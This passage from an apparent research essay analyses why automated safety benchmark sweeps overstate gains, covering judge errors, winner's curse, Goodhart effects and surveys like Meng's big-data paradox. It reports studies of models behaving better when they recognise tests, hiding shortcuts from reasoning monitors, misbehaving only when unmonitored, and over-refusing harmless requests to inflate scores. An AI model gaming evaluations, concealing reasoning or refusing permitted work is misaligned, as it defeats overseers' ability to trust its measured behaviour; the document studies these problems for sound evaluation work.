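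*Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (2026) offers a similar guarantee based on a proxy. It aims to select accurate predictions of how much a treatment would help particular people. Nobody can observe the true errors of these predictions, because the same person cannot both receive the treatment and go without it. The method would control the false discovery rate exactly if it had the true errors, but it has to estimate them, and the guarantee weakens according to how often the estimates put a prediction on the wrong side of the threshold for acceptable accuracy. Unbiased estimates are not enough, because they can be right on average and still fall on the wrong side in many individual cases. To know how much of the guarantee remains, a researcher has to know or assume how often that happens.

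### Surveys that were precisely wrong

Survey statisticians have studied a similar problem, in which a large sample is unrepresentative. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a sample average is exactly the product of three numbers:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity being measured, and ρ is the correlation between a person's chance of being in the sample and their answer. For a random sample, ρ is tiny and averages zero.

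Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. Data from a large election survey suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for Trump voters, meaning they were very slightly less likely than other voters to report their choice. If pollsters had answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, and the race was tied, the formula would give an error of 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. The poll would put Trump at 47.5%. The usual margin of error for a sample of that size is about 0.06 points. The 2.3 million answers would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people.

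Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A 95% confidence interval contains the truth about half the time if the bias is twice the standard error, and almost never if the bias is five times the standard error. As a sample grows, the standard error shrinks, so a fixed bias eventually exceeds both multiples.

The same calculation applies to the earlier benchmark example, where a milder tone misled the judge and B was 9 points. Even with unlimited requests, the measured gain would be 9 points away from the true effect of zero. A perfect grader would typically get about as close with only 52 requests in each run.

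COVID-19 vaccination in 2021 was an unusually good test of the paradox because survey answers could be checked against official records of doses given. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys' estimates of the share of adults who had received a first dose with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

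| Survey | Responses | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

The official figures may have been slightly off, but a 5% error in them would only change the 17 points to between 14 and 20. The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Delphi-Facebook survey's weekly estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

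Bradley and colleagues traced part of the error to who answered the surveys. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the Delphi-Facebook sample underrepresented them by nearly 20 percentage points, even after weighting. Correcting for known biases did not remove all of the error. The Household Pulse survey adjusted for education and race but still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 percentage points.

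A second case comes from India, where *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared two surveys with official vaccination records from May to September 2021. Both surveys overestimated the share of adults with a first dose, and the one with around 25,000 responses was less accurate than the one with around 2,700. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, quotes an explanation for the paradox, which is that the error bars cover only sampling error when they should cover total error.

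In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Delphi-Facebook survey, replied to an early version of the US analysis. They accepted that their survey overestimated vaccination, but argued that they had designed it to detect changes and compare places. A bias that stays the same over time does not affect an estimate of change. By early May, the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate was close to the CDC's, with a rank correlation of 0.8. A random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to match its rankings that summer. The survey was therefore far more useful for ranking states than for estimating the national rate.

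This reply matters for sweeps because they also measure changes. But in the vaccination surveys, Bradley and colleagues found that the errors grew from a few points in January to the May figures, so the big surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. Reinhart and Tibshirani had good reason to expect a stable bias over short periods, since the same survey sampled much the same people each week. There is less reason to expect one in a sweep, because each intervention deliberately changes the model that produces the answers, and the change may affect how the judge reads them.

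The analogy is limited because Meng's formula covers errors in who gets into the sample and assumes that answers are recorded correctly. A safety benchmark can have an unrepresentative set of requests, but it can also mark the answers wrongly, which Meng describes as a much harder problem. Both kinds of error leave a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value. Meng also notes that ρ cannot be estimated from the sample itself, since anyone who could do so could calculate the error and remove it. The errors in the vaccination surveys were found only because official records were available for comparison.

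### Meehl's paradox

The example so far assumes that 750 of the 1,000 interventions have no effect on the metric. An older argument from psychology suggests that this number is too high. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, argued that when two groups of people differ in one respect, they almost never have exactly the same average on anything else. Meehl and a colleague compared 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, in data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of the possible pairs.

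If almost every null hypothesis of "no difference" is false, a sufficiently precise study will almost always find a difference. A psychologist whose theory predicts only the direction of the difference will then be right about half the time, even if the theory is worthless. Meehl contrasts this with physics, where a theory often predicts a particular number. Better measurements make a theory's test harder to pass in physics, because the result must fall closer to the predicted value, but easier to pass in psychology. Meehl (1990) restated the point and listed more reliable measures and larger samples among the improvements that make psychology's tests easier to pass.

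A safety sweep usually tests the same kind of weak prediction, that an intervention will move the score in the safer direction. Meehl thought his argument was somewhat less convincing for true experiments, in which researchers assign the treatments, but he believed it still held with smaller effects. It seems likely to hold for interventions that retrain a model. Retraining usually changes many of the model's weights, so the expected score is unlikely to stay exactly the same.

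Suppose 900 of the 1,000 interventions have no effect on the safety property but shift the score slightly, half of them up and half down. The other 100 are real improvements. With a large enough benchmark, the sweep detects the 100 real improvements and the 450 interventions that raise only the score. Almost none of these detections are flukes, so the false discovery rate for the metric null is close to zero. But the target false share, the fraction of detections that don't improve safety, is 450/550, or 82%.

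In a blog post, *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman calls Meehl's comparison with physics "a big deal" and says he missed it on earlier readings. One reader objected that a directional prediction can still be a serious test, because more data will show that it is wrong if the true difference runs the other way. The objection is fair and applies to sweeps, where a large benchmark reliably removes the 450 of the 900 useless interventions that make the score worse. It can't remove the other 450, because they improve the score.

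Meehl's argument applies to the safety property as well as the metric. Few interventions will leave a model's real behaviour exactly unchanged, so many "useless" ones may improve it trivially. The target null is then technically false, but nobody would count the change as a safety discovery. Serlin and Lapsley, in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, answered Meehl with a "good-enough principle", under which researchers test against a margin instead of exactly zero.

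### "False discovery control was never meant to do this"

A statistician could reasonably object that this argument faults the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for failing at a task it wasn't designed for. The procedure's guarantee covers only the null hypotheses being tested, and in the running example that guarantee holds.

The objection is correct, and the mistake comes later, when someone interprets the result. Sargsyan states the guarantee in the standard way, as a limit on how many "reported discoveries are false". This is accurate if "false" means that the tested null hypothesis is true. But a safety team that reports 270 interventions at a false discovery rate of 10% will probably describe them as 270 ways of making the model safer. A reader would then expect about 27 of them to be useless, when in the example 170 are.

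Meehl saw the same tendency among psychologists to "carry over" the small probability of a statistical error into confidence in the theory itself, though he thought none of them would explicitly claim that a p-value of 0.001 made a theory 99.9% certain. This mistake is even easier to make with a sweep, because the metric often has the same name as the property. If a benchmark is called a harmlessness score, "improves harmlessness" can describe either hypothesis.

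Developers run these benchmarks to learn how a model will treat the people who use it. Defining safety as the benchmark score would remove the ambiguity, since B would be zero and every metric gain would count as a safety gain. But developers would still lack the same evidence about how the model will treat its users.

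## How a safety metric can improve when safety does not

The running example assumed that 150 of the 250 metric gains came with no improvement in the safety property. An intervention can produce such a gain in at least four ways. It can change how often the judge makes mistakes, make the model refuse more requests of every kind, make the model better at recognising a test, or teach it to hide the behaviour that the metric counts. Most measurements so far come from comparisons between models, prompts or training runs rather than from sweeps, but the same arithmetic applies.

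### When the judge's errors change

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. If a fraction p of the model's answers are violations, then on average

measured rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The measured rate therefore consists of the violations that the judge catches plus its false alarms.

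If an intervention leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the measured improvement equals the true improvement multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would on average measure a 10-point improvement as 8.5 points, and no improvement as zero.

An intervention that only softens the model's tone, as in the earlier example, changes the judge's sensitivity. Suppose that 20% of answers are violations both before and after the intervention, that the judge never raises a false alarm, and that its sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. The measured rate then falls from 18% to 14%, an apparent gain of 4 points even though the true rate has not changed. With 400 transcripts per model, this gain is about 1.5 times its standard error, which is not quite significant at the 5% level. With 10,000 transcripts per model, it is 7.7 times its standard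 error, and the p-value is below one in a hundred trillion, small enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for a billion interventions.

When violations are rare, changes in specificity matter more than changes in sensitivity. If only 2% of answers are violations, the same fall in sensitivity produces a false gain of 0.4 points. But if the judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers before the intervention and 3% after it, the false gain is about 2 points, about as large as the true violation rate. An intervention could cause this just by making the model avoid alarming words in harmless answers.

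Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, looked for errors of this kind by asking six models 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. Follow-up prompts then pressed the models to different degrees. An automatic scorer, which passed ambiguous cases to a language model, marked whether each reply made an unsupported claim. On a balanced sample of 288 replies, the scorer did well overall, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.916 out of a maximum of 1. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% for one prompt to 33.3% for another. These rates are rough because there were only 48 replies per prompt, and a statistical test could not rule out that the true rates were equal.

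A larger, more informative check compared how the automatic scorer and a separate reference rater scored the same replies across 300 model-question pairs. The figures are percentage-point differences in the rate of unsupported claims.

| Follow-up prompts compared | Automatic scorer | Reference rater |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses confidence in the model's knowledge, versus neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 |
| Also insists that the thing exists, versus neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 |
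| Also insists that the thing exists, versus telling the model to assume so and answer directly | −16.3 | −16.7 |

In the top row, the scorer's estimate of the difference was 7.0 points larger than the reference rater's (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 12.8), and the reference rater's figure was compatible with no difference. In the bottom row, the two almost agreed. The scorer was therefore adequate for one comparison and far off for another, and its overall accuracy could not have predicted this. But the reference rater was itself a language model, so the 7 points measure disagreement between two automatic methods, not error against a known truth.

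In principle, anyone who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model can correct the error by solving the formula for p. Crayton tried this for the comparison in the middle row. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, but the interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7 because it relied on so few labelled replies.

### Judges that answer a different question

Sometimes a judge follows its instructions correctly, but the instructions are flawed. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which three AI agents planned a trip together. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. When all three agents could read each other's messages, the measured hallucination rate rose from 28.9% to 55.4%. Rodrigues originally concluded that the wrong destination had spread through the team.

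But the judge flagged any statement that conflicted with the facts, even when an agent was warning that the booking agent had the wrong city. Rodrigues had three other judges relabel 1,832 saved outputs and separate the errors that an agent asserted from those it attributed to someone else. Asserted errors fell by 2.1 points (interval −4.6 to +0.4) when agents could read each other's messages. Of 50 outputs from agents who had seen the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another agent or source and one gave the right city.

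Better judges would not have solved this, since the three new judges reproduced most of the original increase when Rodrigues counted every mention of a wrong value. The evidence for the corrected result is also limited, because it rests on ten trials with shared messages and no human has yet checked the labels. In a later set of trials, asserted errors fell by 5.1 points if two judges had to agree on each one, but rose by 1.6 points if either judge's verdict was enough.

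Here the error made the treatment look worse than it was. In a sweep, the same judge would give a better score to an intervention that stopped agents from pointing out each other's mistakes, even though this would remove a useful check.

Scores also depend on what the judge can see. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six judges rate identical answers with and without comments from other participants in the discussion. The comments raised some judges' ratings and lowered others'. An intervention that adds visible discussion to a transcript could therefore raise or lower the score, depending on the judge, while the final answer stays the same. The judges were also worse at recognising good answers without an answer key, which many safety questions lack. They gave high ratings to answers known to be correct 73.3% of the time without the key and 97.5% of the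 time with it.

Checking that a judge is consistent does not reveal these problems. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence allowed, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the style. Others made a claim broader or more forceful, and human annotators confirmed that these edits changed the correct verdict. When the judges were set to be about equally stable, they kept their verdict after 94.5% of the stylistic edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They missed the change more often when a claim had become more forceful, for instance by losing a hedge, than when it had become broader.

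A judge like this may miss both real improvements and real deteriorations. The percentages come from judging scientific claims, so they may not carry over to judging harmful answers. The same paper also found that predictors using only the surface form of a text reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets that researchers use to validate judges. A judge's high agreement with such labels can therefore come partly from following style, which is one of the easiest things for an intervention to change.

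### When the model refuses more

A benchmark that contains only harmful requests gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. A model can therefore improve its score without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

A hypothetical model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of harmful requests follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An intervention lowers the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 and changes nothing else.

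| Threshold | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 31% |

The benchmark score rises by 24 points. The benchmark contains no harmless requests, so it does not measure the matching rise in over-refusal, the refusal of such requests.

If safety means only that the model does not help with harmful requests, this gain is real but has serious drawbacks, whereas if it means that the model responds appropriately to whatever people ask, the intervention has replaced one kind of error with another.

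The gain can be false even under the narrow definition. Suppose most of the benchmark's harmful requests contain words such as "bomb" or "poison", and an intervention makes the model refuse any request containing them. The model will refuse nearly everything in the benchmark, along with questions about bath bombs and rat poison, but it will still help someone who describes a harmful project in ordinary language. If most misuse looks like that, T is close to zero and B accounts for nearly the whole gain. The benchmark then overstates the intervention's benefit, and a sweep can detect this error only if it also scores the model on harmless requests.

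### When the model recognises the test

Judges and refusals aside, a benchmark can misrepresent a model because the model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. If the model recognises the test in a fraction a of the transcripts, then

measured rate = a × (violation rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (violation rate when unaware)

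Suppose a model commits violations 5% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. An intervention that raises the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test from 20% to 60% reduces the measured violation rate from 17% to 11%. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, it will still commit violations there about 20% of the time. If the model instead behaved worse when it suspected a test, the same intervention would raise the measured rate.

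A model's awareness that it is being tested can grow without anyone aiming for it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a stretch of capabilities training for OpenAI's o3 that came before any safety training. The share of alignment-test transcripts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Even so, the rate of misaligned actions stayed high or went up in many of the tests. A model can recognise a test and still misjudge what its designers want to see.

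A 2025 anti-scheming study by Apollo Research, a safety evaluation organisation, and OpenAI gives evidence that models can score better on safety tests when they know they are being tested. The researchers trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But covert behaviour increased when they edited the models' written reasoning to remove mentions of being evaluated, as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo explains in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. They therefore could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the drop.

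Some newer models react more strongly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable took a test that tempts a model to cheat by taking a shortcut. Half of the experiment used the original prompt, and the other half added an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

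| Prompt | Fable 5.1 took the shortcut | Fable 5.2 took the shortcut | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the added line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

Someone who ran only the labelled version would conclude that Fable 5.2 was a 46-point improvement, but without the label the improvement is only 23 points. Even that may be an overestimate, since the original prompt could also look like a test. These numbers come from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and the post calls them very tentative. The post also reports that on a larger set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 did cheat when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, and peralice's overall impression was that the two models exploit weak grading about equally often.

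Knowing how often a model recognises tests is not enough to correct its score. Anthropic examined audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity. It found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company's published assessment gives little indication of how those choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic has estimated something like *a* in the formula, but correcting the score also requires the two violation rates.

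A safety evaluation may make a model look more or less safe than it is in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations with the same models in real use. In the evaluations, agents working on long tasks came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

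An experiment pointed to the same explanation. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it the evaluation's real objective changed the rate substantially, and telling it a false objective changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction, so the model's belief about the purpose of the test affected its performance.

A test that underrates a model can still produce a false gain in a sweep, because B is the change in the test's error, not the error's initial size. If an intervention helps the model guess correctly what such a test is for, the model's score rises towards its production level while its behaviour in production stays the same.

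OpenAI's evaluations have also made a model look safer than it was. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a new model after incidents that it had not anticipated in its earlier evaluations. It turned the failures into new tests and found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is good evidence that a metric built from real failures can track safety, at least for similar failures.

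OpenAI now relies on several kinds of evidence. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors search for misbehaviour. For fixed evaluations, it discusses evaluation awareness and whether results hold outside the test. It also covers deployment simulation, a method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that starts from real conversations. An automated sweep usually depends on fixed evaluations alone, because they take little enough compute to repeat a thousand times.

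### When training targets the signal

Training a model to improve a metric rewards every change that improves the metric, including changes that only make bad behaviour harder to see. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against a model's written reasoning may make the model better at avoiding detection. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts on a set of tasks and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. Its developer then trains it with a penalty for every shortcut it mentions. After this training, it still takes 100 shortcuts but mentions only 60.

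Someone monitoring only the model's reasoning would see a third fewer shortcuts and might conclude that training had made the model more honest in its work, although it takes shortcuts as often as before. In the earlier formula for judges, the sensitivity of such a monitor has dropped from at most 90% to at most 60%.

It can be hard to tell whether training has removed a behaviour or hidden it. One of the o3 tests puts the model under pressure to falsify a log. Between the end of the model's capabilities training and its release, misaligned actions in this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The share of transcripts in which it reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the model may have learned to do the right thing for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. In the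 second case, its good behaviour might depend on believing that someone is watching. They were still working on ways to tell the two apart.

They also see a risk in turning failures caught during deployment into new evaluations and then improving the model's scores on them, which is close to what OpenAI did after its incidents. This process addresses only the failures that monitoring catches. A model that misbehaves only when it detects that it is unmonitored would not be caught, and repeated rounds could favour such a model.

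## How selecting the best results enlarges the divergence

Selection can raise divergence even if nobody designed any intervention to exploit the metric. A large positive divergence raises an intervention's score, so we are more likely to select it. The top result of a sweep therefore tends to have more divergence than an average one, and under simple assumptions we can calculate how much more.

### The divergence of the top result

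As before, an intervention's measured gain is M = T + B + E, the sum of its real gain, its divergence and its sampling noise. Suppose that across interventions these three parts are independent of one another and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations σ_T, σ_B and σ_E. On average, then, the interventions have no effect on safety and no divergence. The sweep tests K interventions and keeps the one with the highest measured gain.

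1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ_M = √(σ_T² + σ_B² + σ_E²).
2. The highest of K scores averages σ_M × m, where m is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve. This is about 1.54 for K = 10, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000.
3. An intervention with score M has an expected divergence of M × σ_B²/σ_M². On average, the parts contribute to a score in proportion to their variances, a rule that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive for a measure made up of a true value and an error.
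4. The sweep picks its winner by score alone, so the fact that an intervention won tells us nothing about its divergence beyond what its score does. We can therefore put the winner's expected score into step 3:

expected divergence of the winner = σ_B² / √(σ_T² + σ_B² + σ_E²) × m

Replacing the leading σ_B² with σ_T² gives the winner's expected real gain, and replacing it with σ_E² gives its expected noise. If all three standard deviations equal 1, the results are as follows.

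| Interventions tested | Winner's score | Real gain | Divergence | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 4.34 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 5.61 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 10,000 | 6.67 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 |

Suppose researchers re-test the winner of 1,000 on a large set of fresh questions with the same judge. This removes the noise from the estimate, which falls from 5.61 to 3.74 but is still twice the real gain of 1.87.

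If the researchers had unlimited data from the start, noise would not affect the choice of winner. The winner's score would average 4.58, of which 2.29 would be real gain and 2.29 would be divergence. Better data improves the choice, but it raises the divergence by as much as it raises the real gain.

Selection still helps here, because the winner's real gain grows with K. When K is 1,000, the winner has only about a 1% chance of not improving safety. But the divergence also grows with K, so the best result of a larger sweep overstates the improvement more, even after a perfect re-test.

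A correction for multiple comparisons doesn't change this. If all the scores are equally precise, the winner has the smallest p-value, so it passes any of the usual corrections that at least one intervention passes. A stricter correction also selects higher scores. In the sweep of 1,000, about 171 interventions pass when each is tested at 5%, and their average divergence is 0.86. About 12 pass with Bonferroni, and their average divergence is 1.50. The average real gain of those 12 is also 1.50, so the stricter list is better, but its scores overstate safety by more.

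A worse metric can make a sweep look more successful. If we double σ_B to 2 and again assume unlimited data, the winner of 1,000 scores 7.25 instead of 4.58, while its real gain falls from 2.29 to 1.45.

### The winner's curse and its corrections

Statisticians call the upward bias in a winner's estimate the winner's curse, or the optimizer's curse. In the narrow sense, the term covers only bias caused by noise. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces the second name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. In one of their examples, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is all overestimate. The average overestimate shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. Smith and Winkler confirmed this pattern in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) after fixing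 an error in their simulations.

Their remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the worked example, two thirds of the variance in scores comes from T + B and one third from noise, so the winner's 5.61 should shrink by a third, to 3.74. This matches the re-test result without requiring a re-test. To estimate the real gain, researchers would have to shrink the score by two thirds, but they could justify this only if they knew σ_B, which they cannot learn from benchmark scores alone.

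*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) introduces the zoom correction, which gives a confidence interval for the winner by adjusting mainly for candidates that had a realistic chance of winning. For normal errors, the 95% interval is close to the ordinary one, about 2 standard errors either side, if the winner is far ahead. It widens to about 4 if 1,000 candidates are nearly tied, as with Bonferroni. The method works even if the candidates' errors are related in unknown ways. But the interval is for the winner's expected score, T + B.

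*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the curse in AI systems that modify themselves. Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying bank customers' messages and solving school maths problems. In each round, the model normally wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of selection questions. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used.

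The loop's final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its held-out accuracy with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. Existing tools had the same problem. The prompt optimizer GEPA, starting from its own best programs and using 16 questions, reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the held-out gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

For a single round with fresh questions, the paper gives the expected overstatement as

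(1 − h²) × σ × m + (average of c)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured effects within a round, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and m is the expected maximum defined earlier. The "true" effect is the effect on the expected score, T + B. In the worked example, h² = 2/3 and σ = √3, so the first term is 1.87, which equals the winner's noise.

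The term c is an error that all the candidates in a round share, because the system compares them with the same current version on the same questions. It therefore cannot affect which candidate wins. On fresh questions c averages zero, but on reused questions it may not, because the current version may have been selected partly because of luck on those questions. This can bias a reported gain, but c is still sampling error and shrinks with more questions. Divergence does not shrink with more questions, and it affects which candidate wins because it differs between candidates.

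The best correction in the study was to score the first and latest versions on 64 unused questions, which removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Stricter rules for accepting changes improved single decisions but not whole runs. All the tasks had known correct answers and fixed scoring rules, so the check on unused questions did not depend on a judge that could be misled.

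Some researchers use "winner's curse" more broadly, to include systematic error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies algorithms that make decisions such as which city each refugee should move to. Such an algorithm predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each city and picks the placements with the best predictions. Researchers often also use predictions to evaluate the algorithm, because they cannot observe how people would have done in other cities.

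The paper simulates a world in which no placement policy can beat random assignment, yet the usual evaluation method showed stable employment gains of around 60%. A common safeguard is to evaluate policies with a second predictive model, trained on separate data and used only for that purpose. Bastani and colleagues prove that this can fail, because two models with the same systematic bias overrate the same placements. A safety team faces a similar problem when it re-tests a winner with the original judge. Of 55 recent papers on such decisions in *Management Science*, 53 relied on predicted outcomes. Their reported gains may not all be false. After seeing the critique, the team behind one refugee-matching algorithm developed estimates that did not rely on predicted outcomes and showed that the algorithm did improve employment.

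### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The derivation is a case of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, each of which could occur in a safety sweep. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them.

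| Kind | Why the metric and the goal separate | Possible example in a sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The metric measures the goal plus something else, and selection favours both | The top result in the derivation above |
| Extremal | The usual relationship breaks down at extreme values | Warnings make answers somewhat safer, but the top-scoring model adds so many that users ignore them |
| Causal | The metric and the goal are correlated, but changing one does not change the other | Careful models often add disclaimers, but training a model to add them does not make it careful |
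| Adversarial | Someone, or the model itself, games the metric | The model recognises the test and behaves better during it |

Gao and colleagues illustrate two of these effects with answer length. Suppose longer answers are usually better, and a scoring model learns to reward length. If length stops helping beyond some point, the model will overrate very long answers, which is an extremal effect. The effect is causal if longer answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long, since padding an answer with empty sentences will then raise its score without improving it.

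If the only effect is regressional and the distributions are bell-shaped, a higher score always means a higher expected real gain. The other effects, or distributions with more extreme values, can break this rule.

### When a few interventions have extreme divergence

If divergence follows a bell curve, a value five standard deviations above average is almost impossible. Heavy-tailed distributions produce extreme values more often. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains that if two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, one of them is probably extreme and the other ordinary. If divergence has heavy tails and real gains do not, an exceptionally high score is probably due to divergence.

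Suppose that one intervention in 500 in a sweep leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes the judge pass nearly every answer, so that it scores higher than every ordinary intervention. The others follow the earlier bell curves, with σ_T = σ_B = 1 and unlimited data.

| Interventions tested | Chance that at least one breaks the judge | Winner's expected real gain | Real gain if none could break the judge |
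|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 18% | 1.45 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 0.31 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 2.72 |

At first, larger sweeps find better interventions. But beyond some size, a sweep almost always includes an intervention that makes the judge fail, and the expected real gain from the top-scoring intervention falls to zero. A pilot sweep of 10 or even 100 interventions would probably not reveal this problem.

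*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes this mathematically for several distributions, assuming the goal and the divergence are independent. If both follow bell curves, stricter selection keeps improving the goal. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the divergence follows a power law, which has heavy tails, the expected goal first rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back to the average it would have with no selection. In that case, if the average intervention in a sweep had no effect on safety, the winner's real gain would disappear. But if the goal has a heavier tail than the divergence, the highest scores mostly reflect real gains.

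For a power-law divergence, they offer a rough rule for how selective one can be before selection backfires. If the correlation between metric and goal is ρ, the selected fraction should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least the top 49%, and with 0.99, at least the top 14%. Picking the single best of 1,000 would require a correlation of about 0.9999995, which a safety benchmark seems unlikely to reach.

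How far these results apply to safety sweeps depends on how often interventions have extreme divergence, which is an empirical question. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls for studies of how common heavy tails are in real metrics.

### When divergence and safety pull in opposite directions

So far we have assumed that an intervention's divergence is unrelated to its effect on safety. But an intervention that makes a model more fluent and persuasive, for example, could make its harmful answers both more useful to a criminal and more acceptable to a judge scoring them for safety.

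Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the bell-curve calculation to this case. If c now stands for the covariance between T and B (negative when they tend to move in opposite directions), the expected real gain of an intervention with a very high score M is about

M × (σ_T² + c) / (σ_T² + σ_B² + 2c)

They apply this to cases where the property varies more than the divergence, so the covariance can never be negative enough to make the expected real gain negative. If the divergence varies more, the expected real gain can be negative. Suppose the standard deviations are σ_T = 1 for the property and σ_B = 2 for the divergence, with a correlation of −0.8 between them and no noise. The highest-scoring of 1,000 interventions then scores 4.35 on average, the sum of a divergence of 5.80 and a real change of −1.45. It would look like a clear improvement but on average would make the model less safe.

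Selection can do much more harm when the divergence both depends on the goal and has heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which stricter selection makes the goal worse without limit, because the worst candidates also have the most extreme divergence. The divergence still averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, so researchers who checked the metric's average error and variance would find nothing wrong.

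They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever it shows. The metric underestimates how strongly the user adapts. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the metric had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, which most researchers would consider good. The version with the highest metric score, about 61,100, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored about 56,500.

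### When the search learns from its scores

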